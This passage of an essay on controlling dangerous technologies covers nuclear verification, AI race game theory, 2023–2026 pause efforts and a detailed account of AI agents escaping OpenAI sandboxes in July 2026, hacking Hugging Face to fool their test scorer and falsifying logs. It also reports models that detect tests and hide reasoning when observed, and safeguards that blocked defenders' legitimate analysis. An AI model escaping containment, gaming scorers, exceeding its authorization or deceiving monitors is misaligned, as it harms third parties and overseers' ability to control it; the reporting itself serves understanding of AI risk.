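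The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted proof that the other was keeping to the limits on long-range missiles. They agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites, and when the United States scrapped bombers, it left the pieces in the open so that Soviet and later Russian satellites could see them. Inspectors checked what satellites could not see. Under New START, which took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, every missile had its own identifying number and the two sides exchanged lists twice a year. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could arrive at a base at short notice and choose a missile. The hosts opened its nose, with the warheads covered to protect secrets, and the inspectors counted them.

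Spot checks work because a cheat can't know which missile the inspectors will choose. If a share *c* of the missiles carries extra warheads and inspectors check *n* at random, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*.

If one missile in ten is overloaded, inspectors who check ten missiles a year have a 65% chance of catching the cheating within one year and an 88% chance within two. But no treaty has let inspectors count all the warheads in storage or confirm that a particular warhead has been destroyed.

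Cutting the number of warheads also does not remove the risk of launching the rest by mistake. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter planes and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not on board. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack. US government auditors later documented that a test programme had fed simulated attack data into the live warning system. The following June, a faulty computer chip caused another false warning.

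A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less from a submarine offshore. Nobody can recall it after launch, and no existing defence could stop a large attack. Control therefore depends almost entirely on preventing an attack, and the people responsible may have only minutes to decide. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. Other researchers think the fires would produce much less smoke, but the direct casualties alone would be enormous.

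The inspections have since ended. Covid-19 halted them in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement, which left the two largest arsenals without any binding limit. Russia said that month that it would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did, but neither side can send inspectors to check. The United States wants China to join any new treaty, but China refuses because its arsenal, though growing quickly, is still far smaller.

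### Five conditions for control, and how AI compares

Three cases are too few to prove a general rule, but control seems to have been easier when few people had to act, the activity was worth little to them, they had a substitute, others could check on them, and the harm was easy to see.

Governments could bargain with a few dozen CFC makers, and Washington and Moscow could remove most of the world's warheads between them, but fossil fuels have billions of users. AI currently looks more like CFCs, because only a few companies can build frontier models (the most capable at a given time). Once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, that advantage disappears for that model, because anyone with the hardware can run it.

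CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, while fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy. Governments that depend on income from an activity are slow to restrain it, as in Groningen. Governments earn nothing from their nuclear weapons but believe they may need them to survive. AI may present both obstacles, because companies expect large profits from it and governments expect military advantages.

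A good substitute lets people stop using a dangerous technology without losing much. Refrigerator makers had a substitute for CFCs soon after 1987, and electricity companies now have one for fossil fuels. Nuclear powers have no good substitute for nuclear weapons, although strong conventional forces or an ally's protection can reduce a country's need for them. Specialised AI systems could replace general ones for some jobs, but no substitute offers everything companies hope to get from more capable AI.

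Verification helped control CFC-11 and missiles, but it can't make countries act. Scientists measure carbon dioxide very accurately, yet governments still fail to agree on cutting it. AI is harder to check than missiles because outsiders can identify a large data centre from its size and power supply, but they can't see what its owners are training there.

Satellite pictures of the ozone hole made a threat predicted by chemical theory look urgent. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Climate change has had no comparable event, because it mostly makes familiar disasters worse. AI has already caused visible harm, but nobody has seen the loss of control that most worries researchers, and the first case might be too severe for people to learn from it and try again.

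## Attempts to slow AI development, 2023 to 2026

LeCun and Pinker advise people not to build an AI that seems unsafe. The most direct test of that advice is the record of the people who build the most capable models. Since 2023, many of them have said publicly that development is moving too fast, and nearly all of those who said so have kept building.

### Why a developer who fears AI may still race

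Suppose two companies, A and B, can each develop AI carefully or race. Being careful takes time, so a company that races against a careful rival wins most of the customers. The table gives hypothetical profits, with A's listed first.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or be careful. A earns more by racing whatever B does: 10 instead of 6 if B is careful, and 4 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and earn 4, although each would have earned 6 if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies.

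Nobody gets hurt in that table. Now add a catastrophe that costs each company 50, whichever of them causes it. Suppose its chance is zero if both are careful, 10% if one races and 12% if both do. The second racer adds little danger because one reckless developer is enough. The expected loss is then 5 with one racer and 6 with two, and the payoffs become:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
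| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | −5, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, −5 | −2, −2 |

If B races, A's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 12% to 10% and leaves A with a payoff of −5 instead of −2. A can therefore sincerely believe that racing is dangerous and still race. But if both are careful, the danger disappears and each gets 6. Neither then gains by breaking the agreement, because racing alone brings only 5.

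What A needs is confidence in B. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *q*, being careful is the better choice when

6*q* − 5(1 − *q*) > 5*q* − 2(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q* > 3/4.

A promise from B may not make A more than 75% sure, but inspectors inside B might.

This hopeful result depends on what each company believes is at stake. If winning alone brought in 15 instead of 10, racing would be the better choice even against a careful rival. If B thinks the catastrophe is a fantasy, it will still act on the payoffs in the first table and race. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, covers such cases more fully. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the preprint identifies conditions in which both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear being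 the only one, or the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had published a more general model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winning team's *s* is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

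Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which would be worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up holds back only if

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, so the leader can afford a safety level of at most Δ/*e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity (*e* = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, leaving an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. Adding teams can raise the risk, because the gap between the top two tends to shrink.

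Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. Teams take more care when they don't know how close the race is. This is a reason not to publicise who is ahead, but it doesn't count against checking safety practices, because the model doesn't let teams make agreements that could be checked.

Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026).

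### From the 2023 pause letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

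No leading laboratory announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. Musk had founded his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter, and it launched its first model in November. The letter may have had more effect on governments. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models. ChatGPT's sudden success would probably have prompted some of this anyway.

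In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone, so studying them for alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend) would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This argument is reasonable for research but weaker for law, since legislators could have used six months regardless of what the models could do.

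In October 2025 the Institute tried again with a shorter statement that went further. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and several prominent Chinese scientists.

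No government adopted the prohibition that the superintelligence statement called for. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the statement, so it did not bind the people doing the work. By contrast, some of the people who signed the warning about mirror bacteria had hoped to make the organisms themselves and could stop.

The next calls came from inside the companies. In June 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic said that its models were doing more of the work of designing their successors, and that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. On 28 July, a week after news of the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They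 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down, which helps explain why so many signed. More than 1,200 people signed at first, and the number later reached 1,386. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a count from soon after publication, when about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The count used staff numbers from LinkedIn. Many of the senior researchers signed, but most employees did not.

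Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thought the wording was far too gentle. He wrote that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, it would be closed at once. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan were more sympathetic. They pointed out that the request relies on three claims: companies are close to automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and an option to slow down would help. They were unsure how far these claims hold, but thought some preparation would be worthwhile even if the danger was exaggerated.

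The most obvious weakness is that "pacing" has no agreed meaning. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that policymakers will rush into a flawed version unless someone works out mechanisms and ways to enforce them now. According to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026), in August the US government introduced a pre-release security review for advanced models, but companies can choose whether to take part.

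### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei went further than the employees and called for slower development now. He used "pacing" to mean slowing gains in capability so that safety work could keep up, not stopping training altogether.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet by infecting computers and controlling them together. He thought that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

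His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because competition law might forbid such a deal. Third, there would be coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

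Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he agreed and would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. David Sacks replied, as already described, that laboratories could slow down without anyone's permission. This is true, but in the example above, a company that slows down while its rival races gives up 4 units of profit to reduce the danger by two percentage points. His reply works better as a test of sincerity, because a company that never makes any sacrifice unless its rivals do gives outsiders little reason to believe its stated fears.

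President Trump rejected the idea, calling fear of AI a "hoax" and saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", The New Indian Express reported. If leaders believe the latter, they have the strongest possible incentive to race alone and will see almost no agreement as worth signing.

Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI added two models to its new GPT-6 family that month. Neither company had promised to stop releasing models.

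### What the companies held back and what they released

OpenAI slowed its AI development at times. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that the company had paused training of frontier models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Reports of another temporary halt followed in late September.

Between the two, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, even though the testers had told the company they could not say whether the model was safe. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell it was being tested in about half of the safety tests, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of safety. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

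OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6.1 Astra than with its predecessor. On 28 September it said it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Astra was more deceptive than the earlier model and at times failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

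This is good evidence that a company can refuse to release a product it thinks is unsafe, even just before its developer conference. But the decision covered a release, not the development of more capable models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the same day that more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Keeping a model from customers also does not remove the danger inside the company, since an unreleased model caused the trouble that led to the August pause.

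On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with Trump at the White House. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor to assess them, and a board committee to see that problems get fixed. The accord sets no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

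None of the four measures in the accord limits the speed of AI development. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Earlier that day he had said he would "never stifle" the technology's growth, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Musk compared the accord to "grading each other's homework", though he thought this was better than each company grading its own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). Audits could catch careless mistakes, and the signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised, more than two weeks before they signed, to admit outside evaluators.

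On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of AI models into one index, gave it a record score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a gain of five would normally take more than four months, but this one took about two. Later that month Epoch AI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

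By that measure, AI progress did not slow in the two months after the leading developers agreed that it should. But the companies had probably done much of the work on these models before September, so the scores are weak evidence about what pacing could achieve. Any effect of later delays would show up in 2027.

Anthropic announced such a delay on 30 November. It had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued,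 which offset part of the delay.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use the model to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Such a wait limits how many times a year a new model can help to build its successor:

365 / 14 ≈ 26 times a year, 365 / 60 ≈ 6, and 365 / 90 ≈ 4.

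A 14-day wait makes little difference when new models arrive every couple of months. If AI learned to design its successor in a few days, the same wait would slow development significantly, and a 90-day wait would slow it severely.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts. The company also decides for itself which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The delay is probably real, since Anthropic had disclosed it in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But rivals deciding whether to slow down cannot rely on a delay they cannot check and Anthropic can end at any time.

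On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

### Chips, state laws and evaluators inside the companies

Limiting the supply of chips is the strongest physical means of slowing AI. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can make. A handful of governments could therefore restrict the supply, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs. Chips are also physical objects that people can count, unlike software.

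So far, the United States has mainly used this power to hold back China, whose access to advanced chips it has restricted since 2022, rather than its own companies. Even that policy weakened under commercial pressure in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip in return for 25% of the revenue. The deal gave the government a financial interest in the trade it was supposed to restrain, as the Dutch state had in Groningen's gas. New limits would also do little about the chips that companies already own, and developers keep finding ways to get more from each one.

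American states have passed the main laws on frontier models. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect employees who are whistleblowers. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so that fine would be less than 0.2% of their yearly revenue. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law, signed in July 2026, as the first to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028.

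These laws make it harder to hide an accident, but they do not limit how fast a company may improve its models. Companies may also treat them as paperwork. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law while keeping a separate policy that it takes more seriously. Amodei says nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he opposes any federal law that would stop states from going further.

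Evaluators inside the laboratories could see whether a company keeps its promises, which a published document cannot show. Amodei took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic said it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations, keeping the right to redact confidential information and to request delays in publication.

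In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would have without help from AI. Before that, outsiders mostly had to take the companies' word on how much AI was speeding up its own development. But thezvi reports that evaluators get less access than employees do, because companies want to protect their trade secrets. The evaluators also work there by invitation, and they can report what they find but can't stop a training run.

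### The China problem

American opponents of slowing down usually argue that China would overtake the United States. Amodei partly agrees. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. But he thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he wants to protect it with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 29 September, Trump argued, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot." In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, a large lead is a reason to take more care.

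Beijing sees the country that restricts China's access to chips proposing rules that would leave China behind, perhaps permanently. Alberto reports that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep the country out of global AI governance. This is propaganda, but the underlying worry is reasonable. China also has no way to check that American companies would slow down, and the American president has said that he won't make them.

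The race model partly supports both sides. The leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity, so chip controls that widen the lead let it take more care. But if the controls double both the lead and the enmity, the safety level it can maintain stays the same.

The New Indian Express makes a similar criticism of Amodei's plan, drawing on the KU Leuven preprint. In that model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to believe a catastrophe would be more damaging, and having fewer chips does not make it stop. The newspaper complains that the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about accidents with Beijing. That may be unfair, because fewer chips would still slow China down, whatever its leaders believed. But the United States gives up little by sharing evidence of dangerous behaviour, and doing so is the more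 promising way to make China want an agreement.

Any agreement would also need checks on compliance. The test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground explosions because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. Training inside a data centre is just as hard to detect from outside. Amodei proposes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons to a full pause. The lowest level seems the most realistic, because each side has good reason to keep the other from developing such weapons. Limiting the speed of AI self-improvement would require each country to show foreign inspectors its most valuable secrets, or to invent a way of checking that does not reveal them.

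### Who gains from slowing down, and who gains from speed

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, 11 days before it announced the delay. Tech Trenches notes that the shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that xAI had also been raising $20 billion for faster development while Musk endorsed a slowdown.

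Companies in the lead can also benefit from rules that stop every company from advancing. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb the cost of regulation and influence common standards more easily than new competitors can. It recalls that in 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model over fears of misuse that now look excessive.

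Opponents of slowing AI development have interests of their own. Nvidia sells the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has played down the danger of runaway AI. So has Mark Zuckerberg, whose company, Meta, is trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Trump administration has an interest too, because spending on data centres has supported economic growth and the stock market (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

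Nearly everyone involved has a motive, so their sacrifices are better evidence of their beliefs than their statements are. OpenAI lost an October launch. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei says the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. The AI researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, left the industry in September, saying they were "gambling with our lives". These sacrifices suggest that the fear is sincere, but they do not show that it is correct. The companies' sacrifices have also been small compared with what they continue to invest.

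### Is faster AI inevitable?

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very difficult to impose any restraints on it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Others go further and treat the race as inevitable. That view combines the claim that somebody will eventually build very powerful AI with the claim that nobody can change when or how. People who want to slow AI down only need to refute the second claim.

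There is some precedent for slowing a technology. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, listed technologies that people have slowed or largely given up, including human cloning, genetic modification of people, gene drives (which spread a chosen gene through a wild species), nuclear power and genetically modified food. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, collected further cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022) and argued that people underestimate how common restraint is because technologies that nobody built are easy to overlook.

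Grace and Maas were looking for examples of restraint, so their lists show that it can happen but not how often it succeeds. Many of the examples also involve technologies in which a country could fall behind without threatening its security, whereas governments believe that falling behind in AI might threaten theirs. European governments, for example, have kept most genetically modified crops out of their fields for decades, although farmers in the Americas grow them at a profit. Europe gave up some income by doing this, but did not put its security at risk.

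The closest precedent for pacing is probably the 1974 moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments, which join genes from different organisms. Leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend the experiments until they understood the dangers. They met at Asilomar in California the following February to work out safety rules, and most of the work then resumed under those rules. The moratorium lasted less than a year and did not stop biotechnology from becoming a large industry. Amodei is asking for a delay on roughly this scale.

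But the biologists of 1974 were a small group who mostly depended on public money, and the US agency that funded much of their work soon made the safety rules a condition of its grants. A court also enforced limits on human gene editing. It sentenced the Chinese scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison after he announced in 2018 that he had helped to create gene-edited babies. By contrast, a company that breaks the White House accord faces no penalty, and Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait will bind his rivals only if Congress makes it law.

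## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models and datasets. Laws, audits and waiting periods are ways to prevent an accident with AI, but this one had to be stopped when it was already under way. Both companies and a team of outside researchers later published accounts of it, so there is an unusually good record of who noticed the agents, how long that took and what stopped them.

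### Two months of warnings

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to see the models' full ability. But it kept the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access and intended each one to work alone. No model had solved 198 of the tasks, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, and some of them may be impossible.

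The first signs of trouble came during training in May, when agents that needed files they couldn't reach began leaving notes for one another in an internal system that supplied software. In the first note, on 12 May, an agent asked for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this at the time, but OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the security response in July did not realise that the agents had a message board.

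On 27 June a security alarm led staff to discover that agents in an ExploitGym test were using the internal system to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity crashed the system. OpenAI found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI then rebuilt the system, blocked the flaw it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. Early the next day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw, and within hours they had a new message board.

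OpenAI's lead time depends on which of these signs counts as a usable warning. The first note came 60 days before the agents entered Hugging Face, but it was easy to overlook among the records of a huge training run. The alarm of 27 June came 14 days before they entered and was hard to overlook, because staff had investigated it and correctly described what the agents were doing.

### Who noticed the intrusion, and what ended it

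Reuters reporters Satter, Seetharaman and Cai wrote on 24 July that the escape attempt began around 9 July, according to people familiar with the investigation. According to OpenAI's report, the agents were on the public internet on 8 July. In both accounts, the intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which began on a Saturday. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort through security signals, flagged the attack, and the company cut off the agents' access on the Monday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but the company did not know whose it was. The company had also told the authorities.

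Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests. The logs contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and ran it on their own computers. They finished the analysis in hours, though such work would usually take days.

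OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had taken any of its data. A Reuters story by Satter and colleagues says that OpenAI staff spotted clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, though the reporters could not establish what prompted the search. OpenAI says that an automated alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July started its investigation, and that at first nobody connected the alarm with Hugging Face. Both accounts could be true, since staff may have searched the logs because of the alarm. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not say what they were. The story's main finding, that OpenAI learned of its role only after Hugging Face's announcement, matches OpenAI's report.

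On 20 July, OpenAI realised that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI had found login details for Hugging Face among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had stolen them. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

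So Hugging Face, not OpenAI, deliberately stopped the attack, and by then many of the agents had stopped running. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices to study the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that a large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and that they don't know why.

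Other agents carried on inside OpenAI's own network until 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests more than five and a half hours after that day's alarm. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and gained administrator control of a group of research computers. OpenAI believed by 23 July that it had shut down every version of the main model involved, but it found one more on 29 July. LeCun's off switch existed and worked, but OpenAI was late to use it because nobody there knew that the agents were attacking anyone.

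### What the agents took, and why they attacked

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 that used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days. That averages one action every 22 seconds.

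The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of its source code and took many of its passwords and keys. Schneier (2026) writes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seem to relate to cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models or datasets on its site, and OpenAI says its own customers lost no data. With the access they had, the agents could have done much more harm.

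The independent investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how their test's automated scorer worked and how to fool it, not to steal the test's answers, as early reports had said. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

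Nobody asked the agents to attack another company, although LeCun said that they had done what their operators asked. The investigators found that agents joined the attack even after recognising that it was outside their task. In its written reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized".

### What OpenAI changed

After discovering the agents' role, OpenAI temporarily stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the training pause announced on 18 August covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and lasted two weeks for the company's newest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that point.

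This was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But the company said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model not involved in the break-in, was dangerously good at cyberattacks. Its own policy required a pause at that point, so the break-in alone might not have led to one.

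OpenAI now uses AI to monitor agents' reasoning and actions in far more of its training and testing. The system should alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A less careful rival could save that computing power by skipping the monitoring.

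An hour is much better than the 11 days that passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alarm on 19 July, but it may still be too slow. At their average rate in July, the agents would have taken about 160 actions in an hour. On 11 July, they shared Hugging Face's login details on the message board 26 minutes after first extracting confidential data from the company.

### How the agents differed from an earthquake

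After OpenAI repaired its system, its agents looked for another way out, and they reached the internet by a new route less than two days after the system came back online. The faults in Oklahoma could not respond like this when the state's regulator moved wastewater away from them. A repair that stops an AI agent may therefore work for only a few days, because the agent can search for a way around it.

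Unlike a natural disaster, the agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the records they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors rely on. The agents were trying to mislead the scorer, but investigators have to read the same kind of record.

The investigators also needed AI to read the records, because they had about 1,300 very long ones and six days at OpenAI's offices. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one. The investigators' account agrees with OpenAI's on the main points. A future team studying a more capable model could have less reason to trust the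 AI it used.

In other respects, people had far more control over the agents than they have over any earthquake fault. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them by ending their tests. Early on 20 July, responders shut the message board and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By late August, OpenAI had traced much of the behaviour to its training methods, which it could change.

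Stopping one group of agents did not remove everything it had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI therefore had to rebuild systems as well as end the tests. The lasting effects are much smaller than in Groningen, where earthquakes have continued for years after gas extraction stopped, but the incident shows that one AI agent's work can make the next agent more dangerous.

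### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to escape from it.

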